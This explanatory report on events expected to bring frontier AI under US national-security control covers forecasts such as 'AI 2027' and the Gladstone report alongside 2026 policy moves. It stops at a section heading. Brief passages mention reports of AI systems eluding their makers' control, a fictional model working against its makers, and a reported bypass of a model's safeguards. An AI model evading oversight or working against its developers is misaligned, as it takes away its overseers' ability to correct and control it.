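# Events expected to bring frontier AI under national-security control

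## What would national-security control of frontier AI mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, most of them American, build these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The file takes a great deal of money and computing power to produce but very little to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Control over a frontier model therefore means control over who can access the weights, who may use the model, and what the company trains next.

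In the United States, the companies still make most of these decisions under ordinary civilian law. Many forecasters expect defense and intelligence agencies to take over some or all of this authority, and they name events that would trigger the change, such as the arrival of a model that can break into well-defended computer networks or the theft of a model's weights by foreign spies.

Whether such a forecast has come true depends largely on what counts as control. People use the word both for an agency getting to try a model a month early and for an agency running the laboratory, which are very different outcomes.

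### Civilian bodies and security agencies

The main civilian body that tests frontier models in the United States is a small Commerce Department office called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until the autumn of 2026, it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order concerns wording, so the new name does not mean that anyone has measured a new level of ability.

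CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards body. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

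The center is weak for a job of that size. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently made the staff report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

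The security agencies are the defense and intelligence bodies. Three matter most here:

- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses AI for the armed forces.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.
- The Director of National Intelligence heads the whole US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a lawyer and former financial regulator, has held the post since 3 August 2026, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) records.

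Some bodies do security work but count as civilian here because they are not security agencies in this sense. One is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, which helps defend civilian government networks. The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government renamed from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, also counts as civilian despite its name, because it sits in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

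The distinction between the two groups matters because security agencies can classify a test and its result, which prevents outsiders from checking either. It also matters which group makes the final decision when both have a role. The clearest case so far is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the government builds a classified test of hacking ability, and a model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted only on the design of the process and is not among the offices the director must consult on the decision itself. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a licensing system. The White House finished the voluntary framework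 in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

Clayton's second job points the same way, though less firmly. On 4 October President Trump named him head of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton, and of the Pentagon's chief technology officer beside him, frames model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. But the other leaders STL.News lists, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, are civilians. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force agreed at its first official meeting,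 on 15 October, to commission a study from the president's science advisers covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Clayton's appointment gives an intelligence official a strong voice in policy but does not by itself give him a say over any company's model.

Civilian and security bodies sometimes cooperate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI, CISA and the NSA's AI center together wrote ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) act against their operators' rules. A shift of control may look like this for a long time, with the same offices taking part while the power to decide gradually moves between them.

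### Five degrees of control

The table below sorts control into five degrees. The scale was created for this report, and no law or agency uses it. Larkfield is a fictional AI company.

| Degree | What the security agencies gain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early access | They use a model before the public can. | Larkfield gives the NSA a login to its new model four weeks before launch. The launch goes ahead on the planned day. |
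| 2. Testing by security agencies | They run their own tests, often in secret, and reach a verdict. | NSA staff run the model against a copy of a power company's network and tell Larkfield that it got in. Larkfield still decides whether to launch. |
| 3. Security conditions on staff, sites or release | They set terms that the company must meet. | Engineers who handle Larkfield's weights need security clearances, and Larkfield may sell the model only to American customers. |
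| 4. State direction of development and use | They decide what the company builds and for whom. | The Defense Department has Larkfield drop its consumer assistant and train a model to defend military networks. Larkfield keeps its shareholders and its payroll. |
| 5. Ownership or a merged state project | They run the work as the state's own. | The government buys Larkfield and two rivals and moves their researchers into one federal laboratory under the Defense Department. |

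The June order is low on this scale. It invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, which is degree 1, and the classified test is degree 2.

A government can move through the degrees in any order, and it can also loosen its control. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that in June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models, then lifted the suspension after Anthropic assured it that fixes were in place. While the order was in force, it amounted to degree 3. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* describes what appears to be the same episode as export controls on one Anthropic model, Fable 5. Export controls on commercial technology normally run through the Commerce Department, so the government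 can impose a security condition on a company through a civilian office.

It can also be unclear whether a company consented. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the wider launch of its latest model after the administration asked it to. Hindustan Times mentions no order, but a company that wants government contracts, or fears government anger, may treat a request as a command. A description of any real case should therefore cover the degree of control, which agency acted, and whether the company could have refused.

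Some forecasters expect "soft nationalization", in which the state gradually gains control through many such measures without ever owning the companies. Others expect degree 5.

### Control and ownership

A government can have control of a company without ownership, or ownership without control, though the word "nationalization" suggests that the state buys the company. The Trump administration has used each approach in other industries. When Japan's Nippon Steel took over U.S. Steel, the government secured a "golden share", which carries no equity but lets it veto plant closures and other large decisions (SAN, *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*). At the chipmaker Intel, it took a stake of nearly 10% but no board seats, which Thubron (2026) calls passive ownership in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. In June 2026, the administration delayed releases at OpenAI and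 restricted access at Anthropic without owning a share of either company.

A government can take a stake in a company for security reasons. The Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and became its largest shareholder to secure the supply. American politicians began to talk about public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, but their stated aims suggest that this was not a move toward degree 5.

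The talk began when the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with AI companies about the government acquiring shares. Accounts of the report differ on the method. Thubron describes the companies handing over the shares voluntarily, while Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, describes the government buying them. On 5 June Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" the idea, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Part of the returns might go to households as a dividend.

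OpenAI had pushed for something similar. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly raised the idea with Trump in 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. By July the Financial Times was reporting an offer of 5% of OpenAI, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Altman wanted every large American developer to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents each year. None of the others had said they would join, and SAN notes that such a fund would probably need an act of Congress. Anthropic proposed a "digital dividend" instead, which the government would fund with taxes on AI companies. According to Hindustan Times, observers saw OpenAI's offer as an attempt to get closer to an administration that was increasing its scrutiny of the industry.

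Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) calls it the first federal bill to give the public a stake in AI. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations. A 5% dividend on that sum would be $350 billion a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that, in fairness, everyone should share in the wealth from AI because it rests on the collective knowledge of humanity.

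The bill would give the state real power over the companies as well as money. A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and could block company decisions, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. But the president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and Sanders's office describes no role for defense or intelligence agencies. The state would own half of each company without giving security agencies any more control than they have now. Degree 5 therefore covers ownership only where it puts security agencies in charge of the work.

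Foreign customers might not draw that distinction so clearly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, and compared this to American distrust of the Chinese firm Huawei. His concern also holds in the longer run, because if one government acquires voting shares for their dividends, a later government could use them for other purposes.

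### What counts as a trigger

A trigger is an event or finding after which a government takes a step towards control that it would not otherwise have taken at that time. Rivalry with China is a standing pressure, not a trigger. It has influenced American AI policy for years and may well be the deepest reason why security agencies care about frontier models, but because it is always present, it cannot explain why a measure came in June and not in January.

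Fear of China is a reason to guard model weights, but also a reason to leave American companies alone. Buntz reports that Trump was due to sign a near-identical version of the June order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had telephoned him to argue that its 90-day review window would slow American laboratories against China. The version he signed twelve days later has a window of up to 30 days. Whatever prompted the order, rivalry with China seems to have weakened it. Clayton expressed the same concern when he took charge of the task force, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

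An event counts as a trigger if the government would not have taken the step at that time without it. This can't be observed directly, so the judgment has to rest on indirect evidence, such as the reasons officials gave, whether the measure fits the event, and whether a plan already existed. Suppose a department intends to require clearances at AI companies from 2028, but a theft of model weights leads it to impose them in 2026. The theft is a trigger because it moved the date. If the department had already planned to impose the rule that week and kept to its schedule, the theft would not be a trigger.

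The June order shows how the test works on a real case. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds highly complicated flaws in software and can work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of these flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the model alongside the order when Trump signed it, and the two fit closely, since the order's threshold concerns only hacking ability. But the order names no model or incident and states its purpose in general terms. Its content and timing suggest that Mythos was a trigger, but they do not show what the White House would have done in June without Mythos.

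The Super Intelligence Force is harder to attribute to a single event. The Associated Press places it in a series of policy changes that Trump made after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The same story mentions alarming reports of AI systems that eluded their makers' control, which came before a voluntary safety pact in September. Trump announced the force as a sequel to that pact. So much happened within a few weeks that the order of events doesn't show which one was the cause.

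### Takeoff speed

Many of the forecasts also depend on takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, this takes years, and each new model is somewhat better than the last, so officials can watch one generation in use before the next arrives. In a fast takeoff, it takes months or even weeks, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research that improves them.

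Government work takes months, so the government's response would depend partly on how fast takeoff happened. The June order allowed agencies 60 days to develop the classified test, and the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days for its report. If takeoff lasted five years, the force could write fifteen such reports in succession, and Congress could pass a law, see how it worked and amend it. If takeoff lasted four months, the first report would arrive at about the time it ended. A government in that position might go straight to degree 4 or 5 because of one alarming test result. It might also do nothing, because the event that would have prompted it to act was over before anyone with authority understood it.

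## Which events do the forecasts name?

The best-known forecasts mostly name the same few events, including a model that can hack important computer systems on its own, a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, and the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated an American AI company. Forecasters disagree more about what would happen next. Some expect the government to respond with a single large AI project. Others doubt that any one event will matter very much, and expect officials to impose one requirement after another on companies that stay private.

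Many of these forecasts concern AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all of it. There is no agreed test for either, so when a forecast depends on one of them being built, it may be hard to tell whether that has happened.

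### A shock, then a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the most influential of these forecasts in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the pressure to build gradually, as more scientists, executives and officials become convinced with each new model that AGI is close. He then expects the first terrifying demonstrations, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself, though he allows that it may be something else entirely.

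He singles out spying as fairly likely to be a major factor in the final trigger. He argues that once people learn how far the Chinese government has infiltrated the labs, every member of Congress and every national security official will have a strong opinion.

A shock could also lead to ordinary regulation, so Aschenbrenner has to explain why it would lead to a project. He gives several reasons:

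- **Security.** A private company probably can't keep out a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing its model a top priority. Stopping such a service would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in rooms built for classified material, and physical protection of data centers. He thinks that this alone would almost justify a government project.
- **Command.** If superintelligence is a weapon, officials will not leave it under the sole authority of a chief executive.
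- **Speed.** Regulators work through evaluations and standards over several years. He expects a period in which the situation changes every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look doubtful, while intelligence reports suggest that China has already stolen the weights.

Aschenbrenner's main precedent for such a sudden change is the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 many American officials were still dismissing the danger, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects the response to AI to be similarly late, crude and dramatic. But the pandemic is better evidence that the government can spend money quickly than that it can take control of companies.

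Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than soldiers taking over the labs' offices. It would perhaps be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud computing companies. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. This falls between 4 and 5 on the five-degree scale, because the companies might keep their shareholders while the work became a single national security project.

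Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security, reached a similar view in April 2025. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris expect "warning shots", which might be shocking demonstrations or, if the country is unlucky, serious attacks or accidents. They think officials will recognize the need for a superintelligence project abruptly, if at all. They give no year and leave open whether the government would nationalize the labs, put them under contract or only offer them incentives.

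Harris and Harris make stronger claims about spying than Aschenbrenner does. They write that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit told them that legislators would want to shut everything down if they knew how compromised one particular lab might be. He meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies. If this is right, infiltration alone can't be the trigger, since it has already happened and hasn't brought the labs under government control. The trigger would be Congress or the public finding out about it.

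Sabotage might have a similar effect. Harris and Harris toured a large AI data center with former special forces operators, one of whom thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The facility's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris value such a facility at $2 billion. They present this as a weakness to fix rather than a trigger for government control, but a successful attack would give officials an obvious reason to post their own guards at data centers and impose their own rules.

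In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The commission was recommending a policy, not predicting one, but its report shows that the idea had reached the federal government within months of Aschenbrenner's essay. The paper adds that the president may already have the legal power to create such a project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires.

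### "AI 2027", month by month

The most detailed forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and a series of OpenBrain models named Agent-1 to Agent-4. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has a strong record in forecasting competitions. The table shows how government control over OpenBrain grows up to October 2027, when the story splits into two endings.

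| Date in the story | Event | What the US government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI starts to take some jobs and create others. | The Defense Department quietly buys more work from OpenBrain, though its own procurement rules slow it down. |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which hacks almost as well as the best people and can run in thousands of copies. | AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president rejects nationalization and adds security terms to OpenBrain's defense contract. |
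| Later in February 2027 | Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights. | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. The president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent. |
| May 2027 | The president and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent. | The contract now requires security clearances within two months for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. |
| July 2027 | Outside testers find that a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, can guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon. | It takes no new control, and OpenBrain releases the model. |
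| August 2027 | Officials see that AI systems now do most of the work of AI research. | It restricts OpenBrain's internet connections, wiretaps its employees and plans how it might seize other companies' data centers. |
| October 2027 | A newspaper publishes a leaked memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. | It sets up an Oversight Committee, in which officials and company leaders manage OpenBrain together. |

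In this story, AI's hacking ability gets the government's attention but leads to little government control. When officials raise nationalization in February, the president's advisers, who are technology-industry leaders, tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He settles for adding security terms to the company's contract. The theft happens before these terms can help, and the government then puts its own people inside the company. Both steps are degree 3, but military staff on site give the government far more influence than contract terms do.

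The clearances in May also lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire some foreigners, some people with suspect political views, and some who sympathize with AI safety, because officials fear they might leak. The company can do without them because AI already does much of the work. One spy still goes undetected until the government starts wiretapping in August.

In August, the speed of research changes officials' minds. They had dismissed a doubling or tripling of the pace as the equivalent of having good assistants, but AI now makes OpenBrain's research about 25 times faster. The White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Carrying out the plan would be degree 4, but the government keeps it in reserve.

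The Oversight Committee in October comes closest to state direction. By then, officials worry that the AI might not obey anyone, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. They consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after employees protest. The result is a shared form of degree 4, in which the government helps run the company without owning it.

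In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini even though the government believes that terrorists with a copy of its weights might have a significant chance of destroying civilization with bioweapons. *AI 2027* explains that the model strongly resists attempts to trick it into helping, so terrorists can't get much from it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. The danger therefore depends on who can get at the model, and the same finding would matter much more if the weights were stolen. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, treats help with bioweapons as a demonstration that could alarm all of Washington.

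China moves earlier in the story, in mid-2026, when its leader begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The leader acts because hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that China is falling behind, not because of any single event.

### How much a war game can show

*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises held while the story was being written. In these exercises, people play officials, executives and rival governments, and respond as a crisis unfolds. The paper also draws on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI policy and AI technology.

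Exercises like these are useful because they make people commit to decisions. A player in the role of president has to decide whether to sign an order, and then deal with a company whose staff are threatening to leave, rather than just write that "the government would step in". The exercises reportedly required much more concrete thinking than is usual in such discussions.

But a war game is weak evidence of how likely an outcome is. The organizers choose the players and the opening situation, and a player who nationalizes a company doesn't have to face shareholders, courts or voters. The story also omits how many of the 25 games ended with the government in control and which events led to it. The games therefore support the claim that these events could plausibly follow one another, but we can't use them to tell whether the chance is 10% or 60%.

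The dates in AI 2027 are uncertain too. The authors later explained that at publication they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They consider their forecast much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, when almost all of the government's steps occur. They also think AI might improve up to about five times faster or slower than in their scenario for 2027. At the fastest rate, the year's progress would take about ten weeks, and the two months that OpenBrain's staff have to obtain clearances would take up most of that time.

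### Soft nationalization

The main alternative to a sudden project is soft nationalization. The term comes from a 2024 forecast, written partly in response to Aschenbrenner, that the government will add measures as its security concerns grow.

Those who consider full nationalization unlikely give several reasons. Frontier AI has attracted more than $1 trillion of private money and employs tens of thousands of people. Some of the leading labs are parts of companies such as Google and Meta, which are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built their plans around AI. Separating the labs from these companies would be legally and financially complicated. American policymakers also tend to believe that the country leads in AI because of private competition. And if lighter measures meet the government's security needs, it has little reason to nationalize the labs.

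The forecast groups the possible measures into 13 kinds, most of which range from mild to severe. To oversee a lab, the government might first ask for data on how people use its models, and later station an official there permanently, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. Measures for staff range from security clearances, through limits on foreign travel, to government employment. Those for ownership range from a minority stake to a complete purchase.

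Three invented cases show how officials might combine them:

- In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia offer top American researchers tens of millions of dollars a year, paid in advance, and hundreds leave. The US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel, and places permanent liaison officers in the labs.
- In 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China has built swarms of drones that can fight without human control. The US government requires clearances for important staff, limits the sharing of research with foreigners, and puts its own representatives on company boards.
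- In 2035, a biotech startup finds that its AI method for developing vaccines also makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. The US government buys the company outright, takes over its staff and bans private research on the method.

Each of these cases begins with a triggering event, so the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mainly about how much the government does after each one. The only company the government buys is a small startup, which matters because officials could pay for a startup and absorb it within weeks but could not do the same with Google.

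The idea of soft nationalization is too broad. Governments inspect banks, license medicines and sign contracts with software companies, but these industries aren't usually described as nationalized. If the term includes everything from a reporting rule to a buyout, almost any policy will seem to confirm the forecast. The forecast is easier to test if it means a gradual rise to degree 3 or 4 through several separate measures. It would then be wrong if the companies stayed at degree 2 for many years, or if the government jumped straight to degree 5.

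The most recent forecast of this kind, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026), argues that soft nationalization is already underway in the United States and divides it into stages. In the first, the government gains visibility through testing and reporting. In the second, it attaches conditions to the training and release of models. In the third, the companies become part of the defense system, with classified projects and priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

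The article names four triggers that could push the United States into the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer says that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn about a major training run or a jump in ability too late, or can't evaluate it independently.
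- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and want guaranteed access to them, along with the power to override the company's rules.
- China makes a breakthrough, or a rival combines frontier models with its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American lead.

The second trigger is unusual because it is a failure of the government's own information. Officials who discover that they have missed something important may demand more control even if the model turns out to be harmless. The article describes Mythos as an early version of the first trigger. It predicts that the companies will end up much like defense contractors, privately owned but with clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to put the government first in a crisis.

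The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 suggests how a dispute might start a move toward national-security control. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting indicated that Amazon's cloud business had warned officials of a possible way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Companies and agencies appear to have improvised because there was no settled procedure for who should decide. The article predicts that this uncertainty will lead to demands for clearer government powers, whether or not the original warning was justified.

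Events in June 2026 fit soft nationalization better than they fit a sudden project. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of Transformer's weekly news bulletin, reported both the June order and the talks about government stakes. Both kinds of measure are on the list of 13, but this supports soft nationalization only modestly, because the list is long and the talks about stakes were mostly about sharing wealth with the public.

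Control might also grow without any visible event. Officials could visit each leading lab and say that their superiors would like to follow its progress and would prefer to keep this unofficial. The lab would probably cooperate, because if it refused it would have to worry about broad laws on the export of military technology. The only trigger would be a change in what a few officials believed about AGI, and outsiders might not learn of it for years.

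### Would China move first?

The Cairo Review expects the Chinese government to steer its labs rather than seize them. The government can already influence a company through licensing, data rules, purchasing and access to computing power, so it would gain less from ownership than the American government would. It also needs private companies to keep attracting talented engineers.

The article lists conditions that might change this: a lab that becomes indispensable but resists guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war or crisis over Taiwan, leading labs that move their computing abroad, or evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's. The article calls the last condition perhaps the most important, because it means that an event that triggers national-security control in the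 United States could also trigger it in China. Even then, the article forecasts that the first response would be tighter licensing and mandatory government access.

Some of this steering is already visible. Harris and Harris cite reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports, and that the authorities told investors to go through a provincial Communist Party committee before approaching the company. These conditions on staff and investment are roughly degree 3. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. The Cairo Review's article, written at about that time, describes leading Chinese labs that were still commercial companies, so that date seems to have been too early.

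### Could a government project provoke an attack?

Some people who see AI as a security problem oppose a national project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one would be dangerous. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a strategy and does not predict whether or when the US government will take control of frontier AI.

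*Superintelligence Strategy* considers how China would respond if the United States gathered its chips and researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence. China could see the site by satellite, and its leaders would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, because success could let the United States dominate them and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. They would therefore try to stop it. They might begin with spying and hidden sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

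Harris and Harris agree that such a project would use too much energy to hide, and they also expect sabotage. But they argue that private labs face the same danger when they get close to superintelligence, so leaving the work with companies does not avoid it. If a rival would consider a company's project no less threatening than a government's, avoiding a national project brings little safety, and the case for having security agencies guard the private labs becomes stronger.

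Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to expect that hacking ability will attract security agencies. They argue that militaries want models that can hack or operate on their own. This is their reply to proposals that countries pause AI development when a model fails a safety test, for example by showing one of those abilities. An intelligence agency may therefore see an opportunity in a test result that alarms a civilian regulator.

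### The forecasts compared

The table shows which of the six kinds of event examined in later sections each forecast of government control names. It omits Hendrycks and colleagues because they do not predict a government takeover.

| | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Soft nationalization (2024) | Harris and Harris (2025) | *AI 2027* (2025) | The Cairo Review (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Yes | One concern among several | Not singled out | Yes, but brings only contract terms | Yes |
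| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, leads to purchase of one startup | Not singled out | Causes alarm but no new control | Yes |
| Theft or infiltration | Yes, probably a major factor | Not singled out | Yes, once legislators learn of it | Yes | Not among its four triggers |
| Military use | Not as a separate event | A rival's weapons, not American use | Not singled out | Supplies the contract that later steps use | Yes, through dependence |
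| AI-driven AI research | Yes, as part of a growing consensus | Not singled out | Adds urgency | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents or loss of control | Not singled out | One concern among several | Yes, as a possible warning shot | Yes, after a leak | A catastrophe could lead to full nationalization |
| Expected degree | 4 to 5 | Gradual rise, with 5 as a last resort | Left open | 3, then shared 4 | 3 to 4, with 5 only in a crisis |
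| Expected year | 2027 or 2028 | None | None | 2027 | Late 2020s |

In these forecasts, one event is rarely enough. The demonstrations Aschenbrenner describes matter because a consensus about AGI is already forming, and in "AI 2027" the government's response to the leaked memo builds on a contract that earlier events had tightened. A real trigger may therefore look unimpressive on its own. It might be the third or fourth alarming event in a year and lead to a large step mainly because officials had already prepared one.

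### How independent are these forecasts?

The agreement among the five forecasts is weaker evidence because the forecasters have, to some extent, read and talked to each other. Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's essay and the US-China commission's report as signs of growing support for government involvement. They credit private correspondence with Hendrycks for part of their account of sabotage between AI powers. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and the 2024 soft nationalization forecast was written with knowledge of Aschenbrenner's prediction.

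The idea predates Aschenbrenner's essay. During research for an earlier report, published in March 2024, a lab researcher took Jeremie Harris aside on a tour and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier AI research. Harris and Harris say that others asked too. This makes it less likely that the forecasts all copied Aschenbrenner, but it also suggests that several of them draw on the same conversations among a fairly small group of people in and around the AI companies.

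Those people know more than most about where the technology is going, but they may know less about how Congress, the courts and the Defense Department behave. Gladstone AI did interview people with government experience, but many of them had spent their careers in espionage or special operations and would notice spies and sabotage first.

The Cairo Review's article is probably the most independent of the five. It draws heavily on Chinese policy, appeared after the events of early 2026, and criticizes how American labs talk about national security. It still names hacking, biology and automated research as possible triggers, which makes those three somewhat more credible. Its four American triggers don't include theft, so the case for theft as a trigger depends more on people close to the labs.

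### Do the forecasts help to cause what they predict?

The Cairo Review's article also criticizes leading figures in American AI for often comparing advanced AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison gives their own government a reason to claim exceptional powers over the technology. Chinese officials, who may already assume that American labs and the American state work closely together, can take it as a statement of American intentions. That gives them a reason to bring their own labs closer to the state. American officials then see this as proof of a race, and the comparison becomes more accurate.

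The article directs this criticism mainly at the heads of AI companies, particularly Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It contrasts them with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who points out that people use his chips for video games and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in looser restrictions on chip sales. But the criticism applies at least as well to Aschenbrenner, who compares AGI to the atomic bomb throughout his essay.

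Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive." He says he usually distrusts government involvement in industry and wishes it were not necessary here. *AI 2027* similarly says that it aims for accuracy and does not recommend the events in its story.

This answers the accusation that a forecaster must want what he predicts, but even a sincere prediction can influence officials as much as a recommendation can. Aschenbrenner's essay also advocates the project. He calls it the only sane option and argues that if it is inevitable, an earlier start would be better. Some people who write about government control say openly that they want to influence what happens, and see publicizing the reasons for control as one of the few ways they can.

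The forecasts' influence is hard to measure. The commission recommended its program a few months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, but the timing does not show that the essay led to the recommendation. The executive order of June 2026 is evidence against such influence, because Mythos is a more likely cause of it than any forecast, and its voluntary scheme bears little resemblance to the project Aschenbrenner described.

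## What moved earlier technologies under military or civilian control?

The armed forces and intelligence agencies did not keep sole control of radio, space technology, cryptography (the science of codes) or genetic engineering when American officials had to decide who should control them. Forecasters who expect a government AI project often compare AI to the atomic bomb, which the US Army built in secret, and anyone who looks only at that case will expect the armed forces to take charge.

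The bomb may also be a poor comparison for AI. In her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) looked for earlier technologies that, like AI, have great economic value, matter to national security, and are used across the whole economy, as electricity is. She rates nuclear technology high for value and security but low for breadth of use, so she leaves it out and studies aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. This section still covers the bomb because so many forecasts rely on it and because the Army became involved later than people tend to assume.

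### Atomic energy

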